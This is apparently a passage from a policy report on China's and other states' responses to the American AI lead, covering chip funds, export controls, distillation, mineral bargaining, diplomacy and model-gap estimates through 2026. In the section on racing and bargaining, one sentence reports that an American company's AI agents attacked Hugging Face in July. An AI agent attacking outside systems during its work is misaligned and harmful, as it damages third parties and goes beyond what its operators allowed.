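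The second Big Fund, which opened in October 2019, is harder to classify. The United States had cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American parts in 2018 and restricted sales to the larger Huawei in May 2019. The fund put more money into chipmaking equipment, where China depended most on foreign suppliers.

### Money for chips

China set up its third chip fund in May 2024, after two rounds of American chip controls. The sums are from Lim (2024), *China is 'doubling down' on local chip development*, a *Fortune* report.

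| Fund | Size in yuan | Size in dollars | American pressure beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 138.7 billion | $19.5 billion | Little |
| 2019 | 204.1 billion | $28.7 billion | Restrictions on ZTE and Huawei |
| 2024 | 344 billion | $47.5 billion | Chip controls of 2022 and 2023 |

The second fund was 47 per cent larger than the first. The same growth rate would have made the third about 300 billion yuan, and it was about 15 per cent larger than that. Two earlier funds are weak evidence of a trend, and American pressure may already have enlarged the second. Still, the comparison suggests that the controls of 2022 and 2023 sped up an existing programme more than they created a new one.

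Success also encouraged Beijing. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip that American officials had thought the controls would keep SMIC from making. Linghao Bao, an analyst quoted by Lim, saw the size of the third fund as a sign of confidence. Earlier investment had also produced expensive failures. A chip factory in Wuhan closed in 2021 without selling a chip, and in 2022 investigators opened a corruption case against the head of the Big Fund.

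The announced sums are a poor measure of China's total effort. Cao (2025), in *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects*, describes a state fund of 60 billion yuan for young AI companies, but part of its money came from the Big Fund, so adding the two funds counts some money twice. The sums also leave out purchases that the state directs but doesn't fund. According to RAND's *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, local budgets have been tight since about 2021, so the state increasingly tells companies what to buy and leaves them to pay for it. Some of the effort is also secret. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that China stopped submitting machines to the main international ranking in 2022, after earlier announcements had led to American sanctions.

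To avoid dependence on American technology, Beijing was willing to steer companies away from chips that Washington allowed them to buy. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker chip mainly for running trained models, to comply with American export controls. Washington blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, then said on television that the United States was not selling China even its third-best chips and wanted to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. Within weeks Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. In September the internet regulator reportedly told the largest companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China.

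China gave up a real benefit by declining American chips to depend less on the United States, which is some evidence that a lead provokes rivals. But it probably did so because Washington had already cut off the supply once. Beijing might well have bought the chips from a leader that was just as far ahead but had never restricted them.

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, makes the same distinction in testimony to a US House committee (Chan, 2026). He says China's chip plans predate the controls, but argues that two waves of American action greatly intensified those plans. The first Trump administration blocked Huawei from using Taiwan's most advanced factories and kept the best Dutch chipmaking machines out of China. The Biden administration then introduced its chip controls. Chan thinks the controls slowed Chinese AI in the short term and may speed up Chinese chipmaking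 in the long term. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites similar arguments from other analysts, including one that scarcity forced Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently.

Domestic companies supplied 41 per cent of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, according to figures Chan cites. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had held 90 per cent or more of the market. American bans and Beijing's instructions caused part of that change, so Chinese chips had improved less than it suggests. SMIC still had to make its best chips on older machines, using a slow process that ruins many of them. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the kind of machine China could not buy, though Chan expects commercial use to be years away.

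### DeepSeek's R1 and the turn to open weights

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. Just over four months later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek, a Hangzhou laboratory owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1, which performed about as well on many tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek let anyone download R1's weights and explained its method, which relied on rewarding the model for correct answers to problems a computer could check. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day, as investors wondered whether AI companies would need so many chips.

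DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which it trained on about 2,000 H800 chips. It valued the computing time for the final run at less than $6 million, excluding earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips. Nvidia had made the H800 for China by slowing the connections between chips to meet the 2022 rules, and Washington banned it in 2023. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes how DeepSeek reorganised the work among its chips to make up for the slow connections. The case therefore shows that a Chinese laboratory could do well under the 2022 rules, but it is weaker evidence of what one could do under the tighter rules that followed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for him than money.

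Private investors responded to R1 much as the race models predict, increasing their effort when the gap narrowed. Before R1, some had given up on competing with American laboratories. The start-up 01.AI had backed away from building large models, and the investor Allen Zhu Xiaohu had dismissed believers in AGI as delusional. After R1, Zhu said DeepSeek was almost making him a believer. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend more than 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on computing over three years, which ChinaTalk says was more than it had invested in the previous ten. A larger American lead might have deterred such investment.

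The Chinese government was harder to discourage. It set up its largest chip fund in May 2024, eight months before DeepSeek released R1, when Chinese models still looked a year or two behind. Private spending in China remained small by American standards. Alibaba promised about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google each spent between $52 billion and $78 billion in 2024.

Chinese companies also released their models' weights much more freely than the leading American ones. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, ask whether American controls encouraged this. They counted how often developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, copied language-model projects to build on them. Around major American policy events, the weekly number of copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects linked to China and by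 0.012 for those linked to the United States. That is about one extra copy every seven weeks for a Chinese project and one every 19 months for an American one.

The difference was largest around controls that directly limited access to computing power, which suggests that restricting access had some effect. But the controls coincided with a worldwide boom in language models, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer their services in China, so Chinese developers had more reason to build on open models regardless of the controls. Jin and colleagues found that both governments were already promoting open-source AI before the controls tightened. Open release also helped companies with few chips, because users abroad could run the models on their own machines.

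### Gallium, rare earths and the Busan truce

China supplies most of the world's gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use, and refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths. It began restricting exports of these materials in 2023, and each major step came soon after one by the United States or its allies.

| Date | What the United States or an ally had just done | What China did |
|---|---|---|
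| July 2023 | The Netherlands published limits on exports of chipmaking machines | Three days later, required licences to export gallium and germanium |
| December 2024 | Washington blacklisted about 140 companies, most of them Chinese, and restricted advanced memory chips | The next day, banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | President Trump announced high tariffs | Two days later, required licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them |
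| October 2025 | Washington extended its export blacklist to companies that blacklisted firms owned | Ten days later, added five rare earths and claimed control over some foreign goods that contained Chinese material |

China imposed its mineral controls in response to tariffs and export restrictions, and took no comparable step after the release of an American model. The April 2025 controls had little to do with AI. In mid-2025 The Cairo Review forecast that the cost of China's mineral controls would rise over the following months as electric car makers and other companies had to stop production. The October rules applied directly to AI, because Beijing said it would review case by case any sales for advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. They copied the form of the American rules, which also apply to goods made in third countries.

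Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff, then met Xi Jinping on 30 October in Busan, South Korea. China suspended the October rules and its 2024 ban for a year. The United States suspended the extension of its blacklist, also for a year, and halved a 20 per cent tariff that it had linked to fentanyl. China kept its April licensing system, and the United States kept its main chip controls.

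Anthropic expects a long AI lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing. In 2025 China, though behind in AI, had enough leverage from rare earths to stop the United States from widening its export restrictions. On 8 December Trump went further and said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia had lobbied hard for that, so China's threat over rare earths was at most one of the reasons.

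### Diplomacy

On 18 October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed technological monopolies and the use of coercion to disrupt the supply of AI technology. Washington had tightened its chip controls the day before, but Xi was speaking at a long-planned summit, so the timing was probably a coincidence. Two weeks later, at the AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, China signed a non-binding declaration that warned of serious and even catastrophic harm from frontier models.

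American and Chinese officials held their only formal talks on AI risk in this period in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who later made Anthropic's case for chip controls to the US Senate, co-led the American delegation. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and no second round followed. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden, meeting in Peru, agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not previously joined the United States, Britain and France in saying so. This is the closest China came in these years to accepting a term from the United States, but both sides made the same commitment, and there is no evidence that China had planned to give AI control of that decision.

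In 2025 China put more effort into alternatives to American leadership. In February it launched a counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, which had left Chinese bodies out of their network. In July, three days after Washington published a plan to export American AI to its allies, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. China offered poorer countries open models, training and a say in the rules. Xi repeated the proposal to Asian and Pacific leaders two days after the Busan meeting, but the organisation did not yet exist at the end of the year.

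### Whether Beijing was racing for general AI

None of this settles what Beijing wanted from AI. If it was trying to reach AGI first, it was contesting the lead Americans care most about. If it mainly wanted good-enough AI throughout its economy, it could tolerate being some months behind.

The best evidence that China's government wanted AI to be widely used is its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) aims for more than 70 per cent of people and organisations to use smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It lists uses from crop breeding to care for the elderly. Chan concludes that policymakers' goal is not AGI, although start-ups such as DeepSeek say it is theirs. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, found no sign of a large state project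 for AGI and reported that most influential advisers doubted that AGI was near.

Beijing's conduct supports the same conclusion. Regulators made companies wait months for permission to release chatbots. The industry ministry's funding for AGI projects covered data centres of only about 1,000 chips each, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. In July 2025 Xi publicly questioned whether every province needed to invest in AI, computing power and electric cars.

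The case that China was racing starts with an April 2023 call by the Politburo, the party's top leadership, to develop *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean AGI or merely general-purpose AI, and an article in the party's newspaper soon afterwards explained it as the latter. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to face up to the gap in AI and redouble its efforts, the clearest instance of a Chinese leader citing the American lead as a reason to try harder.

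Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argue that China is pursuing both widespread use of AI and AGI. The country backs large language models, systems modelled on the brain, and robots that learn from the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists consider the robots the most promising route to AGI. CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development* describes how the city pursues both aims by exposing AI to real tasks on a large scale. The AI Plus plan calls for new model designs and very large computing clusters.

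Export controls complicate the argument, because a government that cannot buy enough chips to race for AGI has good reason to say it prefers a slower approach. ChinaTalk responds that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several very large clusters, but scattered them among small and often idle data centres. Beijing's reluctance to accept the H20 supports that response. A government that expected AGI within two or three years would probably have taken every useful chip it could get and worried about self-reliance later. CSET makes a convincing case that Beijing wanted AGI eventually, but until the end of 2025 Beijing was not doing what it would take to get there first.

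Beijing had never raced on an American scale and had nothing to withdraw, so its restraint was not a concession to American strength. That restraint might also be temporary. Rendall and colleagues warn that China could feel compelled to race if it came to believe the American story that a race was under way. The Cairo Review's essay concluded in mid-2025 that Chinese officials knew of the idea of a decisive strategic advantage but had probably not thought through its implications.

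### How the responses sort by the end of 2025

| Response | What China did | What it was mainly reacting to |
|---|---|---|
| Concede | Nothing clear, since the nuclear commitment was mutual and cheap | Neither |
| Join the leader | Nothing | Neither |
| Hedge | Bought Nvidia chips while paying for substitutes, until mid-2025 | Denial |
| Catch up alone | Third Big Fund, Huawei's AI chips, discouraging purchases of the H20 | Denial, on top of older plans |
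| Follow closely and copy | R1, other open models, distillation | The lead |
| Build a coalition | Governance initiative and the proposed organisation | Both, and a wish for influence |
| Bargain | Rare-earth controls, then the Busan truce | Tariffs and denial |
| Sabotage or attack | No publicly known case against American AI | Neither |

The American lead seems to have spurred Chinese companies, while the chip controls seem to have spurred the state. Companies quickly imitated ChatGPT and o1. The state already had a chip programme, and the controls gave it a stronger reason to spend on it. By October 2025 the party's proposals for the next five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. In the preface to Rhodium Group's *The Next Generation of Chinese Industrial Policy* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce likewise describes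 Beijing as doubling down under pressure from home and abroad.

China imposed its harshest measures, the controls on minerals, in response to tariffs and export restrictions. This supports the prediction that denying a rival access to technology provokes it, but not the prediction that a lead alone does. Beijing also sought a settlement once it had something to trade, as the Busan truce shows. It did not form a military alliance or attack anyone over AI. American officials found Chinese hackers inside the networks of power and water companies, but they linked the intrusions to a possible war over Taiwan.

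The concession prediction did worse, since China cut none of its efforts and accepted no limits on its AI. But these years were not a fair test, because the American lead was shrinking and Beijing never had to decide how to respond to a gap it could not expect to close. Dan Wang wrote in a late December 2025 letter, quoted by the Lowy Institute, that China was behind the United States in AI, "but not by years".

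## 2026: How China acted while still behind

In 2026, estimates of China's lag behind the United States in AI models ranged from two to about nine months, and Chinese state media described the difference as 3 per cent. The size of the gap affects how to interpret China's conduct, because a rival that is months behind has much less reason to give up than one that is years behind.

### How far behind Chinese models were

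Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one index. Every leading model on that index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The newest models compared date from December 2025, so the evidence for 2026 comes mostly from tests of individual Chinese models.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the leading US models. On the tests DeepSeek reported, the model was only about two months behind. The choice of questions explains most of the difference. On a well-known public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per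 cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI's overall scores imply that GPT-5.5 would solve more than nine in ten of the tasks that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the best open models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind in hacking ability in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Both models it tested, V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, were Chinese. But AISI compared open models with closed ones, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other skills.

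Beijing's Moonshot AI announced a stronger model, Kimi K3, on 16 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The institutes also gave the models 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 never did.

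K3 looked much closer to the frontier on other measures. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), an independent commentator's analysis, put it only one to two months behind on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, which gives most weight to short coding problems and tasks for AI agents. K3 was four to five months behind on a provisional score that followed Epoch's method. Epoch's method gives more credit for hard questions, and K3 did worse than a seven-month-old American model on difficult mathematics.

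The 3 per cent figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the gap at 15 per cent early in the year and 9 per cent in May. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported it in October, along with an estimate by Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, that the gap was two to three months. A percentage gap in test scores does not convert directly into time. Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points in the first months of 2026, which was about 5 per cent of a leading model's score but represented four months of progress.

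Another figure popular in Chinese media has the same problem. Global Times (2026) cites a Stanford University report that gave the best American model a lead of 2.7 per cent in March on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Leading models there are rated about 1,500, so the lead is about 40 points. Under the usual formula, voters would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. These votes measure what ordinary users notice, but most users do not ask a model to break into a network or do original mathematics.

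ChinaTalk points out that all these comparisons use release dates, and that American companies often hold back their best models for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It estimates that this hides about two months of the American lead, which would make the actual gap about nine months.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
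| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, April 2026 | 8 months |
| AISI | Hacking by open models, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on a version of Epoch's index, July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| ChinaTalk | General ability of released models | 6 to 7 months, or 13 to 14 if China could not follow American work |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | Performance scores, autumn 2026 | 3 per cent |

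Results from the independent tests are fairly consistent, with released Chinese models four to eight months behind released American ones. They also suggest that the gap narrowed in 2026, although this may be partly because American companies held back some models.

These estimates measure how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese one is now. A rival's planners would also want to know how long it will take to match the newest American model. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models would reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. If Moonshot and Z.ai each kept to their own faster trends, they would reach it at the end of December 2026.

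### How a follower gains from the leader

A Chinese laboratory trying to match a new American coding model already knows that the goal is possible, so it can avoid many of the failed experiments the American company paid for. Its researchers can also read what the company publishes and pick up ideas from friends in the industry. DeepSeek's R1 had followed OpenAI's o1 in this way.

The laboratory then collects the American model's answers. Anthropic does not sell to China, but resellers offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some also sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data. When the answers are programs, the laboratory can run them, keep those that work and train its own model on them. It can then train the model further on similar tasks, with a computer checking the results.

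Qian cites an estimate that post-training, in which a model learns from specialised examples and practice after its general training, used about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and is projected to use 55 per cent by late 2026. Followers can save the most by copying at this stage, because good answers from a stronger model replace some of the expensive trial and error.

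Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. In February it counted 16 million exchanges with Claude, about 13 million of them by MiniMax, which concentrated on coding. In September it accused Alibaba of 151 million exchanges. Outsiders cannot check these counts, and better detection may account for some of the increase.

American companies now hide the step-by-step reasoning behind their models' answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and other measures have cut the data that copiers obtain by 90 to 99 per cent. ChinaTalk doubts that the measures will be enough. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Customers can also see a coding model's edits and commands, because these run on their computers.

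The laboratory also needs chips, which it can smuggle or rent abroad. By waiting a few months, it can pay less than American companies did for the same practice tasks. ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months without distillation, but suspects that this understates the benefit of following because it leaves out cheaper data, stolen secrets and proven methods.

Chinese engineers have made important discoveries of their own, particularly in using computing power efficiently, but American companies can adopt those too. Global Times cites a Bloomberg report that Meta used Alibaba's Qwen model in training one of its systems. So far China has gained more from this exchange because it has been behind.

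### What following means for a leader that slows down

Longer testing before release may do the leader little harm, because its followers also wait longer for something to copy. But it can make the leader look weaker than it is. scaling01 thinks Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up partly because American companies were cautious about releasing their best models. Public rankings may therefore show the American lead shrinking when it is actually stable or growing. Chinese leaders who know this have reason to worry about unreleased American models.

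Using less compute would set the leader back more, but only to a limited extent, because each improvement in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one. In ChinaTalk's figures, a 16-to-1 advantage in compute gives a 13-month lead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth roughly 3.25 months. The table is based on the assumption that distillation always wins back half of the resulting lead.

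| Share of its compute that the American side uses | Advantage in compute | Lead without distillation | Lead with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 50% | 8 to 1 | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 25% | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| 12.5% | 2 to 1 | 3.3 months | 1.6 months |

By this calculation, the United States could set aside three-quarters of its compute and still lead by about three months. The result is optimistic because Parrack's estimate of the compute advantage is much lower, at 3.5 to 1, and because the past trends come from a period when AI contributed little to its own development. If AI speeds up AI research, a small difference in capability could grow quickly.

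A follower that slows because it has less to copy has not given up, and it may respond by doing more of its own research.

### From Mythos Preview to Xi's speech in Shanghai

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. AISI found that this model and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023. For China, these jumps were the closest thing in 2026 to a sudden widening of the lead, in a field where the leader could use its advantage against a rival. Access to Mythos Preview was restricted, so Chinese laboratories could not easily learn from it.

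It is hard to tie any Chinese action that spring to Mythos Preview. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot announced K3 in July, but a large model takes months to prepare, so much of that work probably began before Anthropic's announcement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication about AI risks among the results of Trump's May summit in Beijing and the next summit in September, along with a trade truce that now runs until 10 January 2027.

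At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi urged countries to use open-source AI, offered to help poorer ones and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices" (The Daily Jagran, 2026). Without naming the United States, he said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies.

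In his speech, Xi offered other countries an alternative to American AI, which resembles an effort to build a coalition. But open models also suit companies that are short of chips. The speech also continued an existing policy, since Chinese leaders had made similar offers in 2023 and 2025.

Chinese state media grew more confident after K3. In August, the China Daily editorial *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) said that American dominance was no longer assured and that the lead was narrowing. A government that believes this has little reason either to settle for second place or to attack the leader.

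### September: rejecting the plan, accepting talks

On 21 September, about a week after China's commerce ministry rejected Amodei's proposal for pacing, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for open development of AI and said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a reprint of a *Global Times* article, quotes Chinese experts who thought American advocates and opponents of a slowdown shared the aim of containing China.

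The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no company would slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Kydd's work on trust suggests why an essay would not convince a suspicious rival. Anthropic later delayed a training run, which was a stronger signal, but a small one.

While officials were rejecting the plan in public, they were discussing AI with the Americans. On 21 September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported candid and constructive exchanges on AI during trade consultations. Xi then visited the White House, where he and Trump agreed on 25 September to start a formal dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was to meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The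 White House claimed that Xi had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The two leaders also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to test models before release and keep people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

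China gives up very little by taking part in the channel. The best-known incidents of 2026 involved American models, so Beijing would probably receive more useful warnings than it gave. The agreement does not limit how fast Chinese companies may develop AI.

### November: the Shenzhen meeting

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Washington issued its rule against Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead.

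The rule took effect on the day the presidents met, but Xi did not cancel the meeting or make a public issue of chips. He said the two countries should manage differences they could not yet resolve and avoid escalation. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that he also called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control.

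The next day Bessent announced an agreement that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". It also gives the Chinese news agency's account, in which Xi spoke only of keeping AI under human control in general. If Bessent's account is right, the agreement extends the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons, but neither government has explained what counts as a major military action or how each could check the other's compliance.

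Trump also told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. He had resisted new guardrails in September, and a day before speaking to reporters he had told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed any global regulation that would control or stifle AI. He was also under pressure at home, where technology outages had led him to replace the White House cyber director. The United States therefore shifted its position on AI rules more visibly than China did, despite its lead.

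### Plans, chips and open models

In March the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved a five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 that calls for research spending to grow by more than 7 per cent a year, the same minimum as in the previous plan. That is a large and sustained effort, but the target gives no sign that the American lead in AI made Beijing raise total research spending above the earlier trend. The party had already made chips a more urgent priority in its proposals of October 2025.

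China kept choosing its own chips over some of the better American ones. Washington said in January that it would review licences for certain advanced chips case by case, but NDTV reported in September that Beijing was still avoiding Nvidia's H200. Trump said in November that if the United States did not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". Huawei had planned to roughly double output of its main AI chip in 2026, but meeting that target would still leave China far behind in compute.

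Refusing the H200 probably set China back less than it appears, because Chinese companies could rent American chips in Southeast Asia. If the November rule closes that route, Beijing will face a harder choice. It could let its companies buy more American chips, which Trump says he will limit to older models, or accept slower progress while Huawei and SMIC improve. Buying would be consistent with hedging, while refusing again, when doing so would slow China more, would be stronger evidence that American denial provokes China.

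Leading Chinese laboratories mostly continued to publish their models' weights in 2026. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot all released or promised the weights of their main models that year, though Alibaba had withheld those of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. If Beijing or the companies thought they were about to take the lead, they would have more reason to keep their best work private, as American companies do.

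Chinese AI companies competed mainly on price and reach. Global Times puts the price of DeepSeek's V4 Pro at $3.96 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of output, against $20 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In the month to early October, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Kumari cites a report that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from the AI platform Hugging Face in 2025, a larger share than American models. Washington responded in October by ordering civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems.

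### Racing and bargaining together

In 2026, China raced and bargained at the same time. Its companies kept releasing stronger models, the state kept funding chip independence, and officials refused a slower pace that would have left China in second place. The government also kept a trade truce, accepted regular talks on AI and held back from an immediate break over the November rule.

The agreements on AI are weak evidence that China made concessions. Its acceptance of a regular dialogue is a change, since it had let the 2024 talks lapse after one meeting. But Xi had already called for human control of AI in his 2023 governance initiative, and the new commitments bind both countries. Shared fear of accidents explains the agreements at least as well as American strength does, especially after an American company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

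There is little sign that the American lead provoked China in the most dangerous ways in 2026. Chinese officials complained about containment, as they had for years, and threatened countermeasures over chips, not over Mythos Preview or any other model. As in 2025, they responded most sharply to restrictions on access. China also had more to lose from a confrontation while the truce lasted and its laboratories were learning from American ones.

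China did not face a commanding lead in 2026, so the year cannot show how it would respond to one. The gap between released models stayed well below the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants, and Chinese leaders may have believed the much smaller figures in their own press. The budgets and models of 2026 also reflect earlier decisions by officials and companies, so any reaction to Mythos Preview or the November chip rule may not appear until 2027. The trade truce expires on 10 January, and China's response to the chip rule after that date will be an early test of whether it still prefers bargaining when Washington cuts off more of its compute.

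## 2023–2026: How other states behind in AI have acted

Most governments trail both the United States and China in AI and have no prospect of overtaking them. They must still choose whose chips and models to depend on, and how much to spend on avoiding dependence. If a commanding lead attracts other states, these governments would move closer to the United States and stop building alternatives. By late 2026 many had moved closer to the United States but were still building alternatives.

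### Chips for the Gulf

In 2023 G42, the main AI company in the United Arab Emirates, used Huawei equipment and held shares in Chinese technology companies. American officials feared it could pass chips or know-how to China. That December its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said G42 could not work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese hardware. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024.

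The UAE had to wait longer for the chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that capped sales of AI chips to most countries, including the UAE, and exempted only 18 close allies. Trump withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, and then visited Abu Dhabi, where the two governments agreed on a framework for importing hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. Work began there on a data-centre campus that should eventually draw 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. In November Washington approved 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for G42 and the same number for Humain, a Saudi state company, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026).

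The first shipment reached the UAE in May 2026. Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026) reports that the UAE had accepted safeguards under joint oversight with the United States, and that the first 200 megawatts of the campus, 4 per cent of the total, would open soon. In July the Commerce Department allowed the UAE government, G42 and American companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI to receive AI chips there without a licence, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026). The UAE joined an export category made up mostly of NATO members and other allies, which did not include Israel or Saudi Arabia.

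In return, the UAE renewed a promise to match its own data-centre spending with investment in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. The department also praised the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026, so military help may have mattered as much as any wish to keep the UAE away from China. Senator Elizabeth Warren suspected a private motive as well, saying that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49 per cent of a Trump cryptocurrency company. She also warned that chips could still reach China.

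The UAE chose the American side in chips, where Washington could check its behaviour, but went on using Chinese models that anyone can download. Its ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said of American technology that "we are not hedging, we are not diversifying", though he had good reason to say so while asking for more chips. The National's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (2026) describes a parallel effort to build "sovereign AI", meaning systems that keep sensitive data and infrastructure under Emirati control. In September 2025, a university in Abu Dhabi and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

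### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica ("silicon peace") in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and data centres for AI. Its founders were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. According to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, the group had 25 signatories by August 2026, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on access to AI.

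Joining Pax Silica commits a state to little. In the founding *Pax Silica Declaration*, members support joint work on supply chains, tighter scrutiny of investment, and cooperation in protecting sensitive technology. They also agree to coordinate against dumping and overcapacity, which are common complaints about Chinese industry. In exchange, they receive a promise to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration specifies no sums of money, chip quotas or penalties. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics call the group non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and object that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

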